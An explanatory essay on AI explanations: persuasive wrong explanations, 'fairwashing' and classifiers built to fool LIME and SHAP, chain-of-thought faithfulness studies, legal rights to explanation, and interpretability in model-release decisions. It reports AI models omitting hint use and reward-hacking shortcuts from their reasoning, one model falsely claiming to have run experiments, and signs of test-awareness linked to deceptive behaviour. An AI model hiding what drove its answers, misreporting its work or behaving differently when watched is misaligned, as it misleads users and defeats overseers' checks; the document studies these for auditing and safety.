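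Ratings depended heavily on the subject. In biology and medicine, people rated wrong answers higher than right ones (5.10 against 4.76), while in mathematics and logic they rated them lower (3.95 against 4.98). A reader can sometimes find a bad step in a proof, but can't check an invented statistic about a drug just by looking at it. Wrong answers also reduced people's trust much more when the questions were easy than when they were hard.

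Fan and colleagues also rank the styles, and report that neutral explanations with citations or statistics were among the most persuasive. That is plausible, but the exact ranking is uncertain. Each of the 126 combinations of styles had only about 49 ratings for wrong answers and 16 for right ones, so some were bound to rank high by chance.

The experiment has two larger limits. Every participant saw an explanation every time, so the experiment can't show how much they would have trusted a wrong answer without one. It also measured participants' ratings, not their decisions, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already found that people can report more confidence in a model without following it more closely.

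### Choosing an explanation that flatters the organisation

An organisation can mislead people without inventing anything, because different attribution methods can give different true answers about the same decision. Suppose a lender's model deducts a total of 10 points from an applicant's score if the applicant is a woman, has been in their job for less than a year, or both. A woman who has been in her job for less than a year wants to know how much her sex counted against her.

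| Method | Points due to sex |
|---|---|
| Change her sex and leave her job as it is | 0 |
| Start from a man with a long-held job and change only the sex | −10 |
| Average over both orders of making the changes, as SHAP does | −5 |

A lender who wants to report that sex made no difference can choose the method in the top row, which gives a correctly calculated but misleading answer. With some methods, the lender can also choose between runs. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that changing only the random seed can change which inputs are "important" according to approximate SHAP scores.

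Whoever gives a counterfactual explanation can also choose which one to give. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for much less. This is true, but the bank leaves out that she would also have got it if she were a man.

A more elaborate method is to publish a simple substitute for the real model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2019) showed that someone can search for short lists of rules that closely imitate an unfair model but look much fairer. Suppose a model accepts 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Rules that rejected 10 of the accepted men, accepted 10 of the rejected women and otherwise matched the model would accept 60 of each. They would agree with the model on 180 of 200 applicants, so the organisation could truthfully say that they describe the model with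 90% accuracy.

Slack and colleagues went further in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) and built the deception into the classifier. LIME and SHAP feed a model altered inputs, many of which don't look like real people. One might be a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The classifier discriminates when an input looks real and applies a harmless rule when it doesn't, so LIME and SHAP mostly describe the harmless rule. In one test the classifier judged real defendants by race alone, but the explanations often pointed to an irrelevant input.

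People outside the organisation can detect both tricks if they have enough access. The errors in the substitute rules example all favour women and disfavour men, which is unlikely in an honest simplification. In *Washing the Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi and colleagues used this kind of difference between groups to detect doctored substitutes. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023), Carmichael and Scheirer detected two-faced classifiers by comparing their behaviour on altered inputs with their behaviour on similar real ones. These tests worked on standard datasets against known tricks, so they don't show that an auditor would catch a new one.

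The simplest check for discrimination is to compare the real decisions across groups, without using an explanation. An auditor who has the decisions and each applicant's sex can see that the lender accepted 70% of men and 50% of women. That doesn't prove that sex caused the difference, but it shows that the substitute rules hide it. An applicant who has only their own decision and explanation can't make this comparison.

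### A language model's account of its own reasoning

The explanations most people now see come from chatbots, which describe their reasoning before or after they answer. The network generates these descriptions too, and they can be sensible yet leave out some of what affected the answer, just as the network in the experiment by Fan and colleagues produced arguments for wrong answers.

To measure omissions, researchers need to know what influenced an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, models learned in training to exploit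 a shortcut to a high score. They used the shortcut almost every time, but in most test environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

A test without planted hints gave much lower figures. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models tended to answer "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time, without mentioning this tendency. This affected 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

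The same Claude model therefore has an omission rate of 75% by one measure and almost zero by the other. The two rates don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues counted only cases where an outside influence had already changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted ordinary questions, most of which probably involved no such influence. The latter test also misses any influence that doesn't lead to contradictory answers. Neither rate measures how often something unmentioned changes the answers to a user's own questions, which is what a user would want to know. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may behave quite differently.

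Users can test some of the explanations a chatbot gives for its answers. If a chatbot ranks a job applicant low and cites a lack of experience, an employer can add five years of experience to the application and see whether the ranking changes, then restore the original and change only the name. If the ranking changes with the name but not with the experience, the explanation was wrong, even if it sounded reasonable. The employer needs to run each version several times to be sure, because a chatbot's answers can vary by chance.

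### When explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people do better than either they or the AI would alone only when they make the AI's answer easier to check. If an AI says that a contract allows early cancellation, a reader can check the answer by reading a quoted clause, but a list of the words that most influenced the AI doesn't offer a comparable check. Mishra and colleagues think this may be why their explanations didn't help people catch errors, since the explanations described how the AI had judged the car but added no evidence about the car itself.

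Directing people's attention to what is odd about a case also helps. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note that an apartment had an unusual layout, people who could see the formula no longer did worse at correcting the model than people who could not. They also corrected its mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model. The researchers suspect that the details of the formula had distracted people from the apartment.

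*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links better-placed trust among clinicians to relevant explanations, signals of the AI's certainty, feedback on its performance, and reasoning that resembles their own. In one study from that review, which mixed right and wrong recommendations, clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often, but not always, raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. Individual clinicians often couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

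Sometimes it is better not to show people the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments to test a procedure in which a person and the AI judge a case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. This procedure was more accurate than giving people advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, and less accurate in three. For expert dermatologists, advice with an explanation was no better than advice without one, while the separate judgements raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. But the procedure needs a second person for disputed cases, and an organisation may not have one.

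People with less formal education may be at greater risk from persuasive explanations. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, people with some college education or less rated wrong answers only 0.19 points below right ones, while those with a bachelor's degree rated them 0.56 points lower. The less educated group relied more on the explanation and less on what they already knew. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as age, but the result suggests that confident explanations meant to help non-experts may harm them the most.

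There is hardly any evidence about how explanations affect people with disabilities. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations on users. Only one included anyone who reported a visual impairment, and three mentioned accessibility, mainly in relation to colour blindness. The most commonly tested methods were SHAP and LIME, whose results usually appear as charts, and explanations of image classifiers are often heatmaps. A screen reader can't convey much of a chart or heatmap unless someone also describes it in words.

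Peixoto and colleagues then built a prototype for an imagined traffic manager with sight loss, and assessed it with experts and in a design session with people who have sight loss. Their preliminary finding is that simpler explanations were easier to understand without sight than detailed ones, and that explanations should come in more than one format. This is useful guidance for designers, but an explanation that is easy to understand doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, as the two-fact formula for apartment prices showed. To find out whether a spoken explanation improves decisions, researchers would have to run the usual three-group experiment with people who use screen readers.

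## Explaining an automated decision to the person affected

The people in these experiments used an AI's advice to make their own decisions. When a lender's software refuses a loan application, the applicant is in a different position because the decision has already been made. An explanation that doesn't make a loan officer's decisions more accurate might still help the applicant decide whether to appeal and what to change before applying again.

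### Why someone might be owed an explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify weak teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses the case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around them, and hold institutions to account for mistakes and unfairness.

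Following T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh holds that an interest gives someone a right only if it is weighty and under threat, the measure in question is needed to protect it, and the burden of that measure is tolerable. The right to explanation therefore covers only high-stakes decisions by hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. It applies to decisions made by people as well as by computers, since an official who refuses to give reasons does the same damage. *Explanation and agency* (2022) reaches a similar view by a different argument. It defends a general right to explanation when choices significantly affect us and we don't understand them, with no special right against machines.

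Vredenburgh argues that evidence of wrongdoing, though easier to provide than an explanation, is not enough for the person affected. Vredenburgh's example is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position would not have known what the evidence meant. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used the score as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. To contest the decision, she needs the employer's reasons for using the score, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation. She also needs a causal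 explanation of what tends to produce the result she wants, so that she can plan.

To limit the burden of explanation, Vredenburgh asks only for the general rule, in plain terms, and free expert help in using it. Australia's system for detecting welfare overpayments, for example, spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. A person in that position who knows the rule can see why their debt notice is wrong, without knowing how the software handled their file. But someone whose file contained another person's wages would need to see the data, because the general rule would not reveal the error.

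In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can supply what people want from such explanations, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. On Vredenburgh's account, however, an institution shouldn't use a system if its decisions impose serious harms or withhold something people are entitled to, and nobody can explain the rule well enough for those people to follow it.

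### When a good record might be enough

Maya Krishnan makes a broader attack in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that those who demand it usually want something else, such as a justified decision or freedom from discrimination. Krishnan thinks it better to pursue those aims directly, since interpreting the algorithm is only one possible way to achieve them.

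For a refused loan, Krishnan's argument is right about discrimination, which an auditor can investigate by comparing decisions across groups. It is less convincing about individual mistakes. If a lender wrongly refuses 2% of 10,000 applicants, none of those 200 people can learn from its good overall record that their own refusal was a mistake. Krishnan could reply that applicants should be able to see and correct their data, which would fix a file that lists a debt someone has already paid. But an applicant who wants to qualify next year also needs to know what the lender counts, which is a form of explanation.

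Some people argue that careful testing matters more than an account of the mechanism, and their best examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would stop it returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Some critics have called preferring an explainable system to a more accurate opaque one a "lethal prejudice". Suppose that among 1,000 people with a certain cancer, an opaque system finds 940 cases and an explainable one finds 910. Choosing the explainable system would miss 30 more cancers.

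*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems even when black boxes are more accurate, because clinicians may prefer them and a system helps only if it is used. Whether this outweighs the loss of accuracy depends on how often clinicians would ignore the black box. If clinicians working alone would find 850 of the 1,000 cancers, and they always used the interpretable system, the black box would still lead to more cancers being found unless they ignored it in over a third of cases.

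Testing a system for one decision also does not show that it is reliable for another. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described how a model can learn from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than others. These patients did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Defenders of reliability reasonably say that hospitals should use a system only for the purpose for which they validated it. Someone still has to notice that a new use differs from the validated one, and being able to read the model makes that easier.

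The argument from reliability is weaker for lending than for diagnosis. A doctor and patient both want the right diagnosis, and further tests will often show whether the system was correct. A lender and an applicant have partly opposed interests, and the lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Its record therefore provides little information about the people it refuses, who are the ones asking for an explanation. A patient also has less use for an explanation of the network than an applicant does. To choose a treatment, she needs to know how certain the diagnosis is and what the options involve, and her doctor can tell her this from trial results.

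Some people would keep the accurate system and add an explanation afterwards. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that such explanations are approximations but says they can still make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Haag found that the average benefit across experiments was near zero, so an improvement would have to be shown for each kind of explanation. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds, probably rightly, a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

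### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use models they can understand directly instead of adding explanations to black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be the black box itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get an explanation of a decision the model didn't make, and they have no way of knowing that.

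Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used. A readable model isn't necessarily fair. This one predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old male defendant, including those with no earlier offences, but people can easily object to that because they can read the rule.

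The main dispute is whether making a model readable reduces its accuracy. In the journal version of the paper, Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. The three-rule list is good evidence for that claim, since one counterexample is enough, but it doesn't show that a simple model will match a complex one on the next problem. Rudin's more general reason is that many different models often predict almost equally well on the same data, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

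This is most plausible for tables whose columns already mean something, such as income and debt, and less so for X-rays, where a single pixel means nothing on its own. For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples from training. A doctor can look at the examples, but an ordinary neural network still computes the similarity, so the model remains partly opaque. A formula is also readable only if it is short, and few people could follow a linear score with 500 inputs.

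It seems fair to ask a lender to show that a complex model does appreciably better than a simple one before using it on people. The presumption in favor of simple models is weaker for diagnosis. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity as a problem in medicine to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or to help clinicians and machines decide well together. If a simple model helped with neither more than a complex one did, there would be little reason to prefer it.

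### What would have changed the answer

Even with a readable model, someone has to choose what to tell the applicant. Imagine a lender that calculates

score = 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt

with both amounts in thousands, and accepts anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores 15 − 6 = 9, and the lender refuses. One counterfactual explanation is that she would have passed if she had earned 2 more, because 0.5 × 32 − 0.3 × 20 = 10. Another is that she would have passed if she had owed about 3.3 less, because 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 16.7 is also 10, after rounding. Both statements are true. So is a third, that she could have earned 1 more and owed about 1.7 less.

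The lender decides which of these statements she hears. If her wage is fixed but she has savings, only the statement about debt is useful to her. Choosing the "smallest" change doesn't determine which statement to give, because income and debt have no common scale. Measured in money, earning 2 more is the smaller change. But if incomes typically vary by 10 between applicants and debts by 25, the income change is 0.20 of the usual variation and the debt change is 0.13, so the debt change is smaller.

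Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and principal reasons* (2020) that such explanations assume a person can change one number without affecting the others. The applicant might follow the lender's advice by taking a better-paid job further away, and borrow 4 to buy a car for the journey. Her income would rise to 32 and her debt to 24, and her score would fall to 8.8. The advice also assumes that the lender will still be using the same formula when she applies again. If the lender uses a neural network, the score need not rise steadily with income, so an applicant who would have passed with 2 more in income might have failed with 3 more.

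Neither statement shows whether the rule is fair. Suppose the lender has no evidence that people with more debt repay less often, and subtracts 0.3 for each thousand owed because a manager guessed the figure. The applicant would still have passed by owing 3.3 thousand less. To defend the rule, the lender has to show that debt predicts missed payments and argue that it is acceptable to count it. The counterfactual also may not help her become a safer borrower. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system refused credit from why someone isn't creditworthy. If the applicant moves a debt into her husband's name, she removes the reason for the refusal without becoming more creditworthy. This is one reason Vredenburgh wants people to learn what generally leads borrowers to repay, and not only what changes the score.

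Lenders worry that explanations give away their formula, and in this example they would. An outsider who knows that the rule is a straight line could work out from the two statements that the lender accepts anyone whose income is at least 20 plus 0.6 times their debt. But two such statements about a neural network would reveal very little of it.

### What the law requires

The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest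 the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the regulation's introduction, and lawyers argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions about them. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet assessed her credit automatically. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this didn't meet the company's duty to explain the assessment, but the authority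 responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough.

The next court to hear the case appointed an expert, who wanted CK to receive the formula, the values it gave her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores to check them against. The EU court instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

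The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation. The basic duty is wider, because people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A company that claims this information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This also gives the authority or court a chance to check whether the explanation is true, which CK couldn't do alone with a favourable score and a refusal.

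Article 22 will often not cover a diagnosis, because a doctor who considers the system's output and then decides for herself has not left the decision to a machine. But in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the same court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Someone might argue the same about a diagnostic score that doctors almost always follow.

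Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to decisions that people make with the help of AI. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation using the system. The explanation must describe the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It is also limited to the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and excludes some of those. The list includes credit scoring and emergency triage. Article 86 doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed in Annex III.

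It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's timetable with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the amended text keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so as written the right is already in force. But the Omnibus also postponed the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, as *Article 113* sets out, and the first section contains the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that there are no high-risk credit scores to explain until that date. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. A court will probably have to decide. In the meantime, applicants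 refused by an automated system can still rely on the GDPR.

American law requires less but is more specific. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the score was too low. But the official commentary lets the lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. The commentary also suggests two ways to pick the main factors. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. In our example, which uses invented averages, the two methods pick different factors.

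| | Points from income | Points from debt |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 15 | −6 |
| Average of those who just passed | 22 | −12 |
| Average of all applicants | 16 | −3 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, a rejected applicant scores 7 points lower on income and 6 points higher on debt, so the reason for her rejection is her income. Compared with all applicants, she scores 1 point lower on income and 3 points lower on debt, so the main reason is her debt. The lender may use either method.

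### Which answers the network can supply

An account of a network's internals could help with only some of this. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose work Vredenburgh uses, distinguishes between knowing the general rule a system follows, knowing how its code carries out that rule, and knowing what happened in one run. Circuits and activation patching mostly provide the second and third kinds of knowledge, but Vredenburgh thinks people are usually owed the first. Like a formula, a list of attention heads would also fail the EU court's test because CK couldn't have used it.

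| What a refused applicant may ask | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Which of my data did you use, and are they correct? | The lender's records |
| What would have changed the result? | Running the model again with different data |
| Does the explanation match what the model does? | Running the model on altered cases, and sometimes its internals |
| Why do you count debt, and why this much? | The lender's evidence and its reasons |
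| Who can change the decision? | The lender, a regulator or a court |

Looking inside the network matters most when nobody can change one factor in the input without changing others. Researchers can easily change an applicant's debt from 20 to 16 and run the model again, but they would find it much harder to remove every trace of age from a letter of application, because age may show in the jobs the applicant lists and the phrases they use. If researchers could show that a direction in the network represents age and not, say, experience, they could change the network's activity along that direction and see whether the decision changed. An auditor could use such a result to check a lender's claim that it ignores age, and then tell the applicant in one sentence whether the claim was true.

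This applicant would have got her loan if the pass mark had been 9 instead of 10. Studying the network cannot explain why the mark is 10. Someone at the lender chose it by weighing expected losses on bad loans against the good customers the lender would turn away, and the applicant can only get that reason from the lender.

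## Relying on interpretability when deciding whether an AI system is safe

A company that is about to release an AI model must decide how much evidence of safety is enough. If it gets this wrong, most of the people harmed will have had no say in the decision. Some of the evidence now comes from the model's internals, and companies describe it in system cards, the testing reports they publish with new models.

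### What Anthropic found inside Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public, while Mythos has looser restrictions in areas such as biology and is only for vetted users. Anthropic mainly tested the model's behavior, but it admits that its assessments "may be fooled by a sufficiently clever model", so it also examined the model's activations.

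It did this with a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activation at one token and describes it in English. A version of Claude used these descriptions to help it read transcripts and look for places where the internal state of the model being studied seemed to differ from what that model wrote. Claude then sorted the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. In February, Anthropic had still described its use of interpretability methods on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as an experiment.

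The September card lists ten patterns, some of them unflattering. In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version had won "in my runs", although it could not run code. The descriptions of its activations included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript alone shows that the claim was false. The activations add some evidence that the model represented the claim as false, which would make it more like a lie than a mistake.

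In another transcript, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, refusing to make major decisions for the user and recommending a therapist. But the descriptions called the conversation a "reward-model scoring example", meaning text produced for grading. If the model behaved well because it expected a grade, the test is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real person. However, the conversation really was artificial, and the descriptions may reflect only its style, not a belief that guided the model's behaviour.

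Researchers could test whether part of a model's activations affects its behaviour by changing that part and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In 2025, Anthropic did this for models' awareness of being tested, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has more than 20 pages on evidence from the model's internals. The equivalent section in September is about four pages long and reports no such intervention.

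Anthropic concluded of the ten patterns that "we do not find any of these to be indicators of significant misalignment concerns". (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) Two facts stated in the card limit this claim. All the activations came from an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved before training had finished, rather than from the model Anthropic released. The transcripts were ones that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Studying flagged transcripts is a sensible way to investigate known bad behaviour, but it is poorly suited to finding bad motives behind behaviour that looks fine, which is the main reason for looking inside a model.

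The section also gives no figures for how many transcripts Anthropic examined, how common each pattern was or how often the descriptions are wrong. Anthropic adds that earlier models showed similar issues, but this is reassuring only if those models were safe. An outside review of a previous card, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), warns that evaluators mostly from the same family of models may agree because they share assumptions. It praises the card's honesty and doesn't claim that the model is unsafe, only that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify.

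### How much this evidence affected the release

Evidence from the internals was a small part of a longer argument. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) first considers what to expect given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, then turns to the alignment assessment. The September card concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low". In August, Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's own alignment tests missed these incidents, which external evaluators caught. Anthropic doesn't say that the activations changed its conclusion.

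Worrying evidence from a model's internals doesn't necessarily stop its release. According to the technology site AllThings.How, when Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representations of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. The site reports that Anthropic had not fully resolved this finding when it released the model. Anthropic did withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, but it did so because of what the model could do. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* (2026), the model would have given attackers ways into every major operating system and browser.

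Fable 5.1's safeguards use the model's internals more directly. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. If it is blocked, an older, less capable Claude model answers instead in most products. Anthropic relies on this system to offer the model to the public, and reports that the system triggered consistently across all the cybersecurity tests. The system can work without an explanation of how the model represents cyberattacks, as long as the probe detects them.

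Developers can also measure how much a probe helps. Anthropic uses some probes to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When Claude Sonnet 5 ran without extended reasoning in a computer-use test, probes reduced the success rate of attacks from 4.86% to 1.04%. They made no difference for Fable 5.1, where only 2 of 2,800 attacks succeeded with or without them.

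Outsiders can send Fable 5.1 requests and see what it blocks, but they can't check what Anthropic reports about the activations. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release. It could prompt the model and read its written reasoning, and Anthropic gave it other information, including scores on 212 benchmarks. But METR was studying how well the model could do AI research, and said it was not verifying whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. The card's section on internals names no outside group that repeated the analysis.

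### How the harm of being wrong affects the standard of evidence

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

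Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same finding can then serve people with different amounts to lose. A 2% chance that a model is unsafe might be tolerable for a company that uses it to write adverts but not for one that uses it to run a power grid.

Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the claim that it is 2%, and could be wrong about that too. Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which contained tumours. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours tends to overstate the danger, and leaving them out tends to understate it. Scientists make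 these choices before they calculate any probability, and the choices affect the result.

Anthropic made similar choices when it rated, on a five-point scale, how much each internal state revealed about the model's motives. Scoring doubtful cases low will miss some bad motives, while scoring them high will raise false alarms. Jeffrey's objection is convincing about the final decision, but someone still has to settle the doubtful cases and should explain how they did so.

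Anthropic doesn't follow Jeffrey's advice, because it gives its overall conclusion in words. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of an earlier card from "low" to "very low" to match a later section, but readers can't tell how much lower "very low" is. In August, Anthropic raised the rating again to reflect its greater uncertainty, though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower one. Such caution is reasonable, but a single word combines what the evidence shows with how careful the company wants to be, so a regulator who wanted to be more or less careful couldn't separate the two.

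### When an overstated result changes the decision

Suppose that a company tests 1,000 models by examining their internals, and that 100 of them are unsafe. If 95% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones pass, then 855 safe models and 20 unsafe ones pass, so 2.3% of the models that pass are unsafe. If 60% of the unsafe models pass, that share rises to 6.6% (60 of 915).

Both figures are below the original 10%, so a pass is somewhat reassuring either way. To decide whether it is reassuring enough, the company has to compare two mistakes. If releasing an unsafe model is *k* times as bad as holding back a safe one, and *p* is the chance that the model is unsafe, release makes sense only when

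*k* × *p* < 1 − *p*, which means *p* < 1/(*k* + 1)

| How many times worse a wrong release is | Highest acceptable chance | Decision at 2.3% | Decision at 6.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Release | Release |
| 25 | 3.8% | Release | Hold back |
| 100 | 1.0% | Hold back | Hold back |

For any *k* between about 14 and 43, the company would release the model if 20% of unsafe models pass the test and hold it back if 60% do. If the company publishes a figure of 20% when the true figure is 60%, it would release models that, by its own standard, it should have held back.

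This can happen without dishonesty. Companies have few confirmed examples of dangerous models, so they would probably check the test on models that researchers had deliberately made unsafe, as in auditing games. If the flaws in those models are cruder than flaws that arise by accident, the 20% could be accurate for those models but not apply to the model awaiting release.

The sample may also be too small. If the company tried only ten unsafe models and two passed, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Retesting can also raise an unsafe model's chance of passing. Suppose the company makes small changes to a model that fails and tests it again, up to three attempts in all. If the attempts are independent and the changes don't make the model safer, an unsafe model has a 49% chance of passing at least once, even though the published 20% is correct for a single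 attempt. A model that eventually passes then has a 5.1% chance of being unsafe.

Real decisions are harder because nobody knows what share of new models is unsafe, and people will disagree about *k*. The company may well choose a lower *k* than the public would, because it gets the revenue from a release while the public bears much of the harm.

### Who controls the research

A company that keeps its weights private decides what anyone learns about the model's internals, because it chooses the method and which transcripts and examples to publish. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that outside testers had only days with the model and that most of the system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. He still thinks the model would probably have been fine to release if someone had tested it properly.

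To check its September card, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. The model judged the draft accurate but wrote, "My reservations concern selection rather than accuracy". It noted that the draft covered two observations from testing only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it couldn't describe them without a third party's approval and that they were less concerning than an incident it had reported. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these reservations. But the review is a poor substitute for an outsider's, because the reviewer was Anthropic's own product and was instructed not to disclose competitively sensitive information.

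Companies also influence which questions researchers study. A tool that helps get a model released is presumably easier to fund than one that might show the model shouldn't be released. This is an argument from incentives, and it doesn't show that anyone has suppressed a result.

A more serious charge is that interpretability gives a company scientific credibility without making its models safer. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, along with diverting resources from other safety work. The September card gives critics some support, because it doesn't state what Anthropic would have had to find in the activations to delay the release. If no finding would have delayed it, the analysis couldn't have made the decision safer. But a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to publish evidence that its model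 knowingly makes up results. The probes also have a practical use in guarding against misuse, whatever one thinks of the analysis of motives.

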